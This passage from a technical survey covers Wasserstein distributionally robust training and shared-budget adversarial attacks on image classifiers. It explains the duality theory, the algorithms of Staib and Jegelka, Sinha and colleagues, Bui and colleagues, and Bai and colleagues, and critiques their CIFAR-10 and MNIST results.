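| Root mean square of 5 ($W_2$) | 100% | 46% | 73% |
| 5 on each image | 100% | 0% | 50% |

In the $W_2$ row, the squared moves may add up to at most 50. The first image uses 4, and the remaining 46 covers 46% of a move whose square is 100. At higher orders, long moves use more of the budget, so the result approaches that of the separate limits.

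*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2021) shows that the worst-case error rate is always the solution of such a packing problem, known as the fractional knapsack. The adversary starts with the images closest to misclassification and continues until the budget runs out, splitting the last image if necessary.

They also show that a classifier's worst-case error against this adversary stays at or below a share $a$ exactly when the $W_1$ budget is at most $a$ times the average distance to misclassification over the most vulnerable share $a$ of the data. In the example, the most vulnerable 90% consists of the first image and 80% of the second, so the product is $0.5\cdot2+0.4\cdot10=5$.

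A shared budget therefore rewards improvements that make no difference under a separate limit for each image. If training doubles the second image's distance from 10 to 20, the worst-case error under an average limit of 5 falls from 90% to 70%. Under a limit of 5 on each image, the error stays at 50% because the second image was already safe. The drawback of a shared budget is that the adversary can move a vulnerable image so far that a person would also give it a different label.

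### Replacing the budget with a price

The dual form of WDRO turns the shared budget into separate problems for each image. Let $c(x,x')=d(x,x')^p$ be the cost of moving an image from $x$ to $x'$, and let $\rho=\epsilon^p$ be the limit on the average cost. An attack gives each image $x_i$ a local distribution $p_i$. For any attack within the budget and any price $\lambda\ge0$,

$$\frac1N\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{p_i}[\ell]\;\le\;\lambda\rho+\frac1N\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{p_i}\big[\ell-\lambda c\big]\;\le\;\lambda\rho+\frac1N\sum_i\max_{x'}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x'),y_i)-\lambda c(x_i,x')\big].$$

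The first step adds $\lambda$ times the unspent budget, which is never negative. The second replaces each distribution with its best single point. Every price thus gives an upper bound on the damage, and the lowest of these bounds is exact:

$$\max_{Q:\,W_p(P_N,Q)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\frac1N\sum_i\max_{x'}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x'),y_i)-\lambda c(x_i,x')\big]\Big\}.$$

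When the Lagrange multiplier on the budget is very high, no image is worth moving. As the multiplier falls, the adversary uses more of the budget, and its use may jump past $\rho$ at some value. At that value, at least one image has two equally good options. The adversary can split that image's mass between them to use exactly $\rho$, which closes both gaps in the chain of inequalities.

In the two-image example, with a loss of 1 for an error, moving the first image is worthwhile when the multiplier is below 1/2, and moving the second is worthwhile when it is below 1/10. The average transport cost is therefore 1 for multipliers between 1/10 and 1/2, and 6 for multipliers below 1/10. The budget of 5 lies between 1 and 6, so the optimal multiplier is 1/10, where moving the second image and leaving it alone give the same value. The formula gives $0.1\cdot5+\frac12(1-0.2)+0=0.9$, the same error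 as before.

The Lagrange multiplier on the budget is also the extra error from one more unit of budget. Raising the budget from 5 to 6 raises the error by 0.1. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) notes that the worst-case value is concave in the budget, so each extra unit adds less error than the one before.

*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) proves that if a worst distribution exists for $N$ data points, one exists with at most $N+1$ points. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the adversary therefore needs to split at most one image.

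*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) shows that a worst distribution need not exist. If the data space is unbounded, the adversary may always do slightly better by moving less probability mass a greater distance. This cannot happen for images with a continuous loss, because pixel values have a limited range.

### Storing a budget for every image

Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, were among the first to apply the shared budget to neural networks. They hoped it would improve robustness on new images. If the true data distribution is within a Wasserstein distance $\epsilon_1$ of the training set, a low worst-case loss at a budget of $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$ also limits the loss under pointwise attacks of radius $\epsilon_2$ on new images.

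The argument is correct, but the budget it needs is probably far too large for photographs. Each new image has to move at least the distance to its nearest training image, so $\epsilon_1$ is at least the average of these distances. Two different photographs almost always differ by much more than 8 brightness steps in some pixel value, so $\epsilon_1$ alone should be well above the usual radius of 8/255.

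Staib and Jegelka search for the worst distribution by ignoring splitting and looking for one new position per image. Ignoring splitting lowers the adversary's average loss by at most $LD/N$ if the loss changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved and no image moves further than $D$. This reduction is negligible for a large training set.

They keep the budget instead of using a price, because no formula gives the price for a desired budget. The price also works badly with the $L_\infty$ norm, since the penalty's gradient is usually zero for all but the pixel value that has moved furthest. Their algorithm stores one number per image, its current budget $\epsilon_i$, which starts at $\epsilon$:

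1. Draw a batch and pool the budgets of its images.
2. Search for the perturbations that raise the batch's total loss most within the pooled budget.
3. Store the distance each image moved as its new budget.
4. Update the weights on the perturbed images.

The fast version approximates the loss by a straight line, as FGSM does, and solves step 2 with a formula. Let $G_i$ be the size of image $i$'s loss gradient, which for $L_\infty$ perturbations means the sum of its absolute entries. A move of size $r_i$ then raises the loss by $G_ir_i$, and the best allocation is

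$$r_i\;\propto\;G_i^{1/(p-1)}.$$

Suppose two images have gradient sizes 1 and 3 and each contributes a budget of 0.1. Their radii are 0.045 and 0.134 with $W_2$, but nearly equal with $W_7$, at 0.089 and 0.107.

The MNIST experiments confirmed this pattern. As $p$ rose from 2 to 7, the stored budgets clustered around 0.1 and the networks behaved more like FGSM-trained ones. But the shared budget did not improve robustness. Single-step pointwise training was competitive with the iterative shared-budget method, and iterative pointwise training did best. Staib and Jegelka suggest that their algorithm may not reach the optimum, or that making the network robust to the stronger adversary may raise its pointwise loss. The test also favoured pointwise training, because the attack used the same radius for every test image.

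### Fixing the price

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, choose a price in advance and let the budget be whatever the adversary spends at that price. For each image they solve

$$\phi_\lambda(x)=\max_{x'}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2\big]$$

by gradient ascent from the clean image, and then update the weights at the resulting point. The noisy adversarial learning of Yang and colleagues adds Gaussian noise to this same problem.

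The inner problem is easy to solve when the penalty weight $\lambda$ is large enough. Suppose the loss is smooth and its second derivative with respect to the input is at most $L$ in every direction. The penalty has a second derivative of $2\lambda$ in every direction, so the second derivative of the loss minus the penalty is at most $L-2\lambda$. If $\lambda>L/2$, this is negative everywhere, so the objective is concave and has a single peak, which gradient ascent reaches quickly.

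The same calculation shows why this only works for small perturbations. For $\lambda>L/2$, the best point satisfies

$$\|x'-x\|_2\;\le\;\frac{\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_2}{2\lambda-L}.$$

If the loss after a move of $t$ along a line is $t+t^2$, then $L=2$. With a penalty of $3t^2$, the adversary maximises $t-2t^2$ and moves by 0.25. With a penalty of $1.1t^2$, it moves by 5. With a penalty of $0.9t^2$, the objective keeps rising as $t$ grows, and only the limits on pixel values bound the move.

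Once the inner problem is solved, training reaches a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a non-convex loss. This result requires smooth activation functions. The gradient of the common ReLU activation, $\max(0,t)$, jumps at $t=0$, so no finite $L$ exists, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for a ReLU network is NP-hard.

### The certificate and its limits

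Duality also provides a guarantee. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, for every budget $\rho$ on the average squared distance and every price,

$$\max_{Q:\,W_2^2(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\lambda\rho+\frac1N\sum_i\phi_\lambda(x_i)+e_N(t),$$

where $P$ is the true data distribution and the labels stay fixed. The error term $e_N(t)$ shrinks with the number of training images but grows with the complexity of the network. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it can be too large for practical use, and they leave it out of their plots. On a fixed set of test images the bound holds without it. That version also covers pointwise attacks on those images with a Euclidean radius of $\sqrt\rho$.

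The certificate limits the average loss, so it bounds the error rate but does not guarantee the label of any single image. The model assigns a probability of at most 1/2 to the correct class of a misclassified image, so the cross-entropy on that image is at least $\log2\approx0.69$. A certified loss of 0.2 therefore allows at most 29% errors.

The guarantee is hard to make informative at the radius commonly used on CIFAR-10. The budget $\rho$ must be about 3.0 to cover the corners of the ball, which lie at a Euclidean distance of 1.74. The term $\lambda\rho$ alone then exceeds 0.69 unless $\lambda$ is below 0.23. With $\lambda$ that small, the argument above guarantees concavity only if $L$ is below 0.46, which requires a very flat loss. If $L$ is larger, the computed bound may be too low, as with the certificate of Yang and colleagues.

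In the MNIST experiments, the guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty falls. At a penalty of 0.37, the inner problem was concave for 98% of the training images. At half that penalty, it was not concave for more than 10% of them. The method matched or beat pointwise training against small perturbations but did worse against large ones, especially in the $L_\infty$ norm. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that for large budgets their method is a heuristic like the others.

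Bui and colleagues later ran it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, testing AutoAttack on 1,000 images at a radius of 8/255:

| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, $\lambda=5$ | 90.9% | 13.7% |
| Fixed price, $\lambda=0.5$ | 83.7% | 39.8% |
| Fixed price, $\lambda=0.25$ | 79.4% | 43.6% |
| Fixed price, $\lambda=0.1$ | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Fixed price, $\lambda=0.05$ | 65.0% | 43.4% |
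| PGD training | 86.4% | 42.5% |
| TRADES | 80.8% | 49.1% |

In the main comparison, which uses a penalty of 0.5, the method does worse than PGD training. With a penalty of 0.25, it scores about a point higher than PGD training under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is seven points lower. TRADES does better on both measures.

### A framework that includes PGD training, TRADES and MART

To let the loss compare the moved image with the original, as TRADES requires, Bui and colleagues use the device that GLOT-DR later extended to several moving copies. They replace an image and its label with the triple $(x,x,y)$, which contains two copies of the image. Moving this to $(x',x'',y')$ costs

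$$d(x,x')+\infty\cdot d(x,x'')+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\}.$$

The infinite terms fix the second copy and the label, so the adversary can move only the first copy. The loss $g$ can use both:

- For PGD training, $g=\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\,\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)$.
- For TRADES, $g=\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\,D_{KL}(f_\theta(x')\,\|\,f_\theta(x))$.
- For MART, an existing pointwise method, the KL term also has a weight of one minus the probability of the correct class on the clean image. Images on which the network is unsure therefore count for more. The clean loss has an extra term that penalises the most probable wrong class.

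The main theorem is that the shared-budget problem becomes the pointwise one if the cost of moving an image equals the distance up to $\epsilon$ and is infinite beyond it. The theorem covers a version of MART whose adversarial examples differ slightly from the original's.

The proof uses the dual form. For any $\lambda > 0$, the infinite transport cost outside each ball keeps every image inside its own. There $\lambda(\epsilon-d)$ is never negative, so the dual value is at least the pointwise worst case. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this term vanishes and the two values converge.

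If no image may move further than $\epsilon$, the average move cannot exceed $\epsilon$ either, so the budget never binds. The theorem therefore recovers the older methods by removing the effect of sharing, and gives no reason to expect the shared version to be more robust. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) credits Bui and colleagues with unifying these methods under WDRO, which is a fair description of the theorem.

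To get something new, Bui and colleagues soften the barrier:

$$\hat c(x,x')=\begin{cases}d(x,x') & \text{if } d(x,x')<\epsilon,\\ \epsilon+\big(d(x,x')-\epsilon\big)/s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A small $s$ makes the cost rise steeply outside the ball. On CIFAR-10, $s$ is 4/255, twice the attack's step size, so a move of 8.8/255 has about seven times the cost of a move of 8/255.

Training repeats the following loop:

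1. Start each perturbed image at a random point in its ball.
2. Take ten steps. Each step moves every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises $g$, then pulls the image back towards the original with a strength proportional to $\lambda$. The algorithm doesn't project onto the ball.
3. Clip all pixel values to the valid brightness range.
4. Update the price with $\lambda\leftarrow\lambda-\eta_\lambda(\epsilon-\text{average }\hat c)$, where $\eta_\lambda$ is a small learning rate. The price falls if the batch has spent less than its budget and rises if it has spent more.
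5. Update the weights to lower $g$.

Bui and colleagues argue that learning the Lagrange multiplier on the Wasserstein budget lets the attack use global information, whereas with a fixed multiplier it uses only local information. But the images share only the multiplier, and once it is set, the algorithm attacks each image separately.

In a synthetic example with two classes in three clusters on a plane, the algorithm moves points near the decision boundary further than points far from it, as intended. Accuracy under attack was 82.6%, compared with 74.5% for PGD training. But both methods were trained at a radius of 1 and tested against attacks of radius 2, so PGD training at a larger radius might have done as well.

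Bui and colleagues tested a WRN-34-10 network on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. AWP, the third baseline, also perturbs the network's weights during training.

| Training method | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.93% | 55.04% | 52.12% |
| PGD training, shared budget | 84.60% | 55.71% | 52.98% |
| TRADES | 85.70% | 56.97% | 53.82% |
| TRADES, shared budget | 84.93% | 57.35% | 54.45% |
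| AWP | 85.57% | 57.78% | 53.91% |
| AWP, shared budget | 85.51% | 58.65% | 54.40% |

All three methods gain under AutoAttack, by 0.86, 0.63 and 0.49 points, but the paper doesn't report variation between runs, and clean accuracy falls slightly with each method. Bui and colleagues point out that AWP combined with TRADES had already reached 56.17% on RobustBench. With a ResNet-18, the AutoAttack gains were 2.3 points for PGD training, 0.8 for TRADES and 0.9 for MART, measured on only 1,000 images.

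The gains are larger under the $L_2$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, where PGD training improves by 5.25 points on average. This attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a weighted score margin, and the experiment used the same few weights for every image. A network whose raw scores are closer together may therefore look more robust than it is.

### Does a larger radius explain the gain?

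Bui and colleagues report that, by the end of training, the soft barrier let 77.9% of pixel changes exceed $\epsilon$, none by more than a tenth of $\epsilon$. In ordinary PGD training, about 80% of the changes lie at or near the edge of the $\epsilon$-ball. The shared-budget perturbations therefore closely resemble those of PGD with a radius of about 0.034 instead of 0.031.

The same measurements suggest that little of the budget shifts between images. The largest pixel change in each image averaged 0.034, and no pixel in any image changed by more than about 0.0345. The largest change must therefore have been almost the same in nearly every image. If much of the budget had shifted from some images to others, the average would be well below the maximum.

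The reported behaviour of the penalty weight is also puzzling. According to an appendix, the average distance usually stays below $\epsilon$, so the weight falls to zero. But the average largest change was above $\epsilon$, so the printed rule should raise the weight. The two statements would be consistent if the code averaged the changes over all pixel values, since that average was 0.0301. Even then, with a weight of zero, the printed loop would allow ten steps of 2/255 to change a pixel value by 20/255. Either the weight stayed above zero on CIFAR-10 or the code limits the moves in some other way.

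Bui and colleagues did run a control for the radius, using a ResNet-18 and PGD attacks:

| Training method | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 | Average gain over six radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, radius 0.031 | 46.0% | 9.5% | – |
| PGD training, radius 0.034 | 46.7% | 10.1% | 0.75 |
| PGD training, radius 0.037 | 44.9% | 10.0% | −0.07 |
| PGD training, shared budget | 48.9% | 13.0% | 3.08 |

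Training with a radius of 0.034 reproduces only about a quarter of the gain. In an appendix, PGD training with a fixed radius of 16/255, or with a radius that grows or shrinks during training, also fails to match the shared-budget method. So a larger radius doesn't seem to fully explain the gain on this network. But the control has no AutoAttack results and doesn't cover the larger network. On the larger network, the shared budget gained only 0.67 points under PGD, about as much as the larger radius alone gained on the ResNet-18.

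Some striking MNIST results probably come from training on perturbations much larger than the nominal radius, which was 0.3 for all methods. Under a PGD attack of radius 0.4, TRADES fell to 0.6% accuracy, while its shared-budget version kept 94.5%. For this dataset, the pull back towards the original image acts on only one pixel value per step, so many other values could move by as much as 0.7 over 40 steps of 0.01 after a random start of up to 0.3. The paper has no MNIST control for the effect of these larger perturbations.

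An independent test on CIFAR-10 also points towards the radius. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained a ResNet-18 three times with each method and measured accuracy after the last epoch:

| Test | PGD training | PGD training, shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.80% | 83.87% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 65.18% | 64.92% |
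| AutoAttack, 6/255 | 53.30% | 53.80% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 41.62% | 42.81% |

The shared-budget method is better at 8/255, slightly better at 6/255, and slightly worse at 4/255 and on clean images. This is the pattern expected from training at a larger radius, although other changes that trade clean accuracy for robustness could also produce it.

Most of the shared budget's advantage over PGD training disappears if training stops at the right time. Both methods reach their highest robust accuracy partway through training and then lose several points. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared the best checkpoints under 10-step PGD and found 52.91% (standard deviation 0.11) for PGD training and 53.23% (0.30) for the shared budget. The figures were 55.64% and 55.82% on a WRN-28-10, and 29.37% and 29.35% on CIFAR-100.

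## Approximating the worst nearby data distribution

The shared-budget methods described so far either penalise movement or keep a budget for every image. Neither finds the exact worst distribution for a deep network, because finding even the worst perturbation of a single image is intractable. Other methods use gradients to set how far each image should move, or first search for adversarial examples and then select those worth the movement they require.

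### Moving all the images together

PGD attacks every test image separately. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, argued that an attacker who wants to raise the average loss should optimise the whole distribution of attacked images. They let a distribution $\mu$ climb the energy

$$E(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_\mu[\ell]+c\,D_{KL}(\mu\,\|\,p),\qquad p\propto e^{-\ell},$$

where $p$ stands in for the data and the KL term, with weight $c$, should drive the attacked images away from it. The climb follows a Wasserstein gradient flow, the counterpart of gradient ascent for distributions. For this energy, mass at a point $x$ moves with velocity

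$$(1+c)\,\nabla\ell(x)+c\,\nabla\log\mu(x).$$

PGD follows the loss gradient. The other term depends on the positions of the other images, so the images affect one another. In practice $\mu$ is a set of particles, one for each test image, and the attack is PGD with this interaction added.

Substituting $p$ into the energy gives $(1+c)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\ell]-cH(\mu)$ plus a constant. The energy therefore increases as entropy falls, the opposite of the entropy term in ADT, and the exact flow would draw the images together. The energy is also convex in $\mu$, which Zheng and colleagues count as an advantage. But convexity helps with finding a minimum, and the attacker wants a maximum, which a convex function reaches at the corners of a set.

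Each image must still stay inside its own $L_\infty$ ball, so the interaction can improve the search but can't raise the highest achievable average loss. A single run of the attack reduced the accuracy of an MNIST network from Mądry's laboratory to about 90.5%, compared with 92.5% for one run of PGD. With ten restarts, the attack reduced the accuracy of the laboratory's undisclosed CIFAR-10 network to 44.71% and took first place on the laboratory's leaderboard. AutoAttack, which attacks images separately, later reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from the same laboratory to 44.04%, so interaction doesn't seem to be necessary for a strong attack.

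### Dividing the budget by gradient size

When the images share a budget, the attacker has to decide how to divide it among them. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, show how to do this for small budgets without using a penalty.

As before, a small move of length $r_i$ raises the loss of image $i$ by about $G_ir_i$, where $G_i$ is the size of its loss gradient. With a $W_p$ budget of $\epsilon$, the adversary therefore solves

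$$\max_{r}\;\frac1N\sum_iG_ir_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1N\sum_ir_i^p\le\epsilon^p.$$

Set $q=p/(p-1)$. By Hölder's inequality, the maximum is $\epsilon\Upsilon$, where

$$\Upsilon=\Big(\frac1N\sum_iG_i^q\Big)^{1/q},\qquad r_i=\epsilon\Big(\frac{G_i}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1}.$$

The worst expected loss is thus the clean loss plus $\epsilon\Upsilon$, with an error that shrinks faster than $\epsilon$. Bai and colleagues adapt this from a general theorem on the sensitivity of WDRO, which also covers adversaries that split an image's mass. Staib and Jegelka's fast method already divided the budget in the same proportions. The theorem adds an estimate of the worst loss and shows that no other way of dividing a small budget raises the loss noticeably more.

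Suppose one image in ten has a gradient of size 1 and the other nine have zero gradients. With separate limits, the average loss rises by $0.1\epsilon$. With a shared $W_2$ budget, $\Upsilon$ is the root mean square of the gradient sizes, about 0.32. The image with the nonzero gradient moves by $3.2\epsilon$, which raises the average loss by $0.32\epsilon$. If all ten gradients had the same size, sharing the budget would make no difference to first order.

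As $p$ goes to infinity, $q$ goes to 1 and the exponent $q-1$ goes to zero. Every image then moves by $\epsilon$, whatever the size of its gradient. The best direction for an $L_\infty$ move is the sign of the gradient, so the attack becomes the fast gradient sign method.

For larger budgets the straight-line approximation fails, and the attack takes many small steps. With $W_2$ and $L_\infty$ moves, each step works as follows:

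1. Compute the loss gradient at every image, and from these $\Upsilon$.
2. Change every pixel value of image $i$ by $\alpha G_i/\Upsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Measure how far each image now is from its original, and take the root mean square of these distances.
4. If this exceeds $\epsilon$, shrink all the perturbations by the same factor.

With $W_\infty$, this procedure is PGD. Step 3 should use the optimal coupling between the original and attacked images, but computing it takes too long, so the experiments pair each image with its own perturbed copy. This pairing can overestimate the Wasserstein distance but never underestimate it, so the attack stays within its budget.

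### The attack on RobustBench models

The choice of loss matters more with a shared budget than with separate limits. Cross-entropy keeps rising after an image is misclassified, so the attack goes on spending budget on images it has already flipped. Bai and colleagues start instead from DLR, the loss in AutoAttack that ignores the scale of the scores. If $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ are the three highest scores, the DLR loss of a correctly classified image is

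$$-\frac{z_{(1)}-z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

which rises to zero as the image approaches the decision boundary. Their rectified version, ReDLR, stays at zero for every misclassified image. An image that has crossed the boundary then has no gradient and receives no further push.

They attacked the CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench and averaged the accuracies:

| Radius | Separate limits, AutoAttack | Shared $W_2$ budget, cross-entropy | Shared $W_2$ budget, DLR | Shared $W_2$ budget, ReDLR |
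|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| $L_2$, 0.5 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

The shared-budget $W_2$ adversary can make any perturbation the pointwise one can, so its true effect must be at least as large. But with DLR, the $W_2$ attack appears much weaker than AutoAttack. It shows a clear advantage, of 12 to 14 points, only with ReDLR.

Networks with similar pointwise robustness can differ considerably in accuracy under a shared budget. One network trained with 100 million synthetic images falls from 66.11% pointwise accuracy to 59.34% under the shared budget. Another of the same size, trained with extra real photographs, falls from 66.58% to 47.97%.

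Bai and colleagues also use the expansion to estimate accuracy under attack without running a full attack. Let $C$ and $W$ be the average clean losses on correctly and incorrectly classified images. If an image's loss rises from $C$ to $W$ when it becomes misclassified, then raising the average loss by $\epsilon\Upsilon$ can cause at most an additional fraction $\epsilon\Upsilon/(W-C)$ of the images to be misclassified. For a batch of 100 images and their largest architecture, the calculation took 1.5 seconds, compared with 2,369 seconds for AutoAttack.

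The resulting figure is better read as an estimate of accuracy, although Bai and colleagues describe it as a certified lower bound. If $C=0.3$, $W=2.3$ and the average loss rises by 0.2, the formula allows accuracy to drop by 10 points. But an image just across the boundary between two classes has a loss of only about 0.69, so the same rise could in principle cause half the images to be misclassified. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that an attack barely changes the distribution of images on either side of the boundary, an assumption that ordinary attacks need not satisfy. At the usual radius of 8/255, the claimed lower bound was higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack for some networks. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the straight-line approximation, which underestimates the loss at that radius.

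### Fine-tuning robust networks against the shared budget

*Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* turns the attack into a training method. It keeps the two terms of TRADES but lets the perturbations share a $W_2$ budget:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\beta\max_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x'),f_\theta(x))\big].$$

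Here $\gamma$ ranges over couplings that move the training data by a root-mean-square distance of at most $\epsilon$. The second term uses the cross-entropy between the clean and attacked predictions instead of the KL divergence.

$\Upsilon$ depends on the whole training set and changes with every weight update, so computing it exactly at each step is impractical. The algorithm approximates it:

1. Estimate $\Upsilon$ from a random 10% of the training images.
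2. Draw a batch and compute $\Upsilon_B$, the same quantity for that batch alone.
3. Give the batch a budget of $\epsilon\Upsilon_B/\Upsilon$.
4. Run the 20-step shared-budget attack within the batch, using ReDLR.
5. Update the weights to lower the training loss, with $\beta=6$.

A batch whose gradients are 1.5 times as large as usual thus gets a budget of 12/255 when the overall budget is 8/255. The attack and the weight update need different losses because ReDLR is flat on misclassified images and so provides no gradient for correcting them.

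The approximation weakens the attack. The original TRADES network had an accuracy of 70.6% under the pointwise attack, 64.0% when the images in each batch shared a budget, and 57.6% when all the images shared one budget. For a network trained on synthetic images, the two shared-budget attacks were almost equally strong.

Training from scratch would take a great deal of computation, so the experiments fine-tune five networks from RobustBench for up to 20 epochs on the original CIFAR-10 images. Before fine-tuning, they either add a little noise to all the weights or replace the last layer with random weights and train only that layer. The best results at 8/255 were:

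| Pre-trained network | Clean | Pointwise attack | Shared $W_2$ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no extra images | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Newer network, no extra images | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Extra real images | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
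| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

Accuracy under the shared-budget attack rose for all five networks. The two trained without extra data gained 7.5 and 9.7 points and also improved under the pointwise attack. The two trained on synthetic images gained 4.9 and 3.8 points, and the one trained with extra real images gained only 1.2 points.

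The abstract says that fine-tuning maintains pointwise robustness, but the three networks trained with extra data lost 1.4 to 3.1 points of it. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning used only the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 images, of which 10,000 went to validation, so the networks lost some of what they had learned from the extra data. The paper suggests training on both kinds of attack from the start to avoid this, but leaves the experiment for future work.

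The results also depend heavily on the settings. Retraining only the last layer lowered the TRADES network's robustness under both attacks in all four configurations, but it worked best for both networks trained on synthetic images. Fine-tuning all the layers of the 200-epoch network at the higher learning rate instead reduced its accuracy under the shared-budget attack from 53% to about 19%.

The experiments lack a control that fine-tunes the same networks with ordinary TRADES perturbations, so some of the improvement in the first two networks may come from additional training rather than from the shared budget. The tests also use the same kind of 20-step attack as the training, without AutoAttack. Later work shows that this 20-step attack greatly overstates accuracy under a shared budget.

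### When a lower worst-case loss means a higher error

Shared-budget training minimises a worst-case loss, but its users care about the worst-case error rate. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that one classifier can have a lower worst-case loss than another but a higher worst-case error rate.

A method that compares worst-case losses can choose a classifier with a much higher error rate. Suppose there are ten classes, and on every image, clean or attacked, one classifier gives the correct class a probability of 11% and each of the other nine slightly less than 10%. Its error rate is zero, but its cross-entropy is $-\log0.11\approx2.21$. Another classifier always gives the correct class 49% and a wrong class 51%. It misclassifies every image, but the method would choose it because its cross-entropy is only 0.71.

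Their theorem extends this to any positive Wasserstein budget and to many common losses, including DLR and the hinge loss. They also prove that ranking classifiers by a loss always gives the same order as ranking them by error rate only if, for each label, the loss takes one value for all correct answers and a higher value for all wrong ones, with the same difference for every label. Such a loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient methods cannot train on it.

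The example involves no attack, so the problem is not specific to Wasserstein budgets. The theorems allow any classifier, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often. On the CIFAR-10 test set, Le, Dao and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with eight other trained networks. One of the eight had higher accuracy under attack than the ResNet-18 but also higher worst-case cross-entropy, for $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_\infty$. Their more extreme reversals use single images chosen to produce them.

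The mismatch has larger practical effects in evaluation. The same shared-budget attack left accuracy at 79% with DLR and 45% with ReDLR, and ReDLR is still only a substitute for the error rate.

### Finding destinations first and assigning mass later

The attack of Bai and colleagues moves all of each image's probability mass to one point and has no step for dropping images that it cannot move across the decision boundary. Moving such an image partway uses budget without adding an error. Le, Dao and colleagues avoid this by separating the search for adversarial examples from the allocation of the budget.

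The search looks for the nearest misclassified point to each correctly classified image:

1. Choose the wrong classes with the highest scores, three of them on CIFAR-10.
2. For each one, step away from the image in the direction that raises its score relative to the correct class. Steps have length $\epsilon/4$, and there are at most 16 of them.
3. When the label changes, repeatedly halve the interval between the last correct point and the first wrong one to locate the boundary more precisely.
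4. Keep the closest misclassified point over all the chosen classes.

Other attacks can supply destinations as well, so an image may have several. Let $Z_i$ contain image $i$ itself and all its candidate destinations, and let $w_{iz}$ be the mass that goes from image $i$ to destination $z$. The allocation solves the linear program

$$\max_{w\ge0}\sum_i\sum_{z\in Z_i}w_{iz}\,\mathbf 1\{z\text{ is misclassified}\}$$

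subject to

$$\sum_{z\in Z_i}w_{iz}=\frac1N\ \text{ for each } i,\qquad\sum_i\sum_{z\in Z_i}w_{iz}\,d(x_i,z)^p\le\epsilon^p.$$

When the objective is the error rate, this is Ho-Nguyen and Wright's fractional knapsack problem, except that the distances are estimated because the true ones are unknown.

The table compares this with sending all of each image's mass to one point. It gives the accuracy of one ResNet-18 per dataset under a $W_2$ budget of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

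| Dataset | Gradient attack, all mass to one point | Gradient attack, optimised allocation | Nearest-error search, optimised allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.71% | 31.42% | 25.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.52% | 8.14% | 4.09% |
| ImageNet | 15.26% | 8.29% | 2.65% |

Very little of the improvement can come from splitting mass, because an optimal attack needs to split the mass of at most one image. On 10,000 test images, splitting one image's mass changes the accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points.

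The improvement comes both from choosing which images to flip and from finding better points to move them to. In the middle column, the gradient attack also runs at $4\epsilon$, which supplies more distant candidates that are unavailable to the one-point version. The results in that column also benefit from the halving step, which shortens moves that overshoot the boundary. Under $W_2$, an image that moves twice as far as necessary uses four times the necessary budget. Across four attacks and three datasets, halving alone lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 points under $W_1$ and $W_2$ budgets. Using the same candidates in both columns would separate the effect of the allocation from that of the search.

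A $W_\infty$ budget limits the perturbation of each image separately, so images cannot share it, and choosing the allocation changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points. Under this budget, AutoAttack was the strongest attack on all three networks, as expected, since it is designed for separate limits.

On all 18 networks tested under $W_2$, the nearest-error search left accuracy at least as low as every other search did. These networks include the two with synthetic images from the fine-tuning experiment. Before fine-tuning, their accuracy was slightly over 50% under the gradient attack, but it is only about 35% under the new attack. The gains of four to five points from fine-tuning may hold under the stronger attack, but nobody seems to have tested this.

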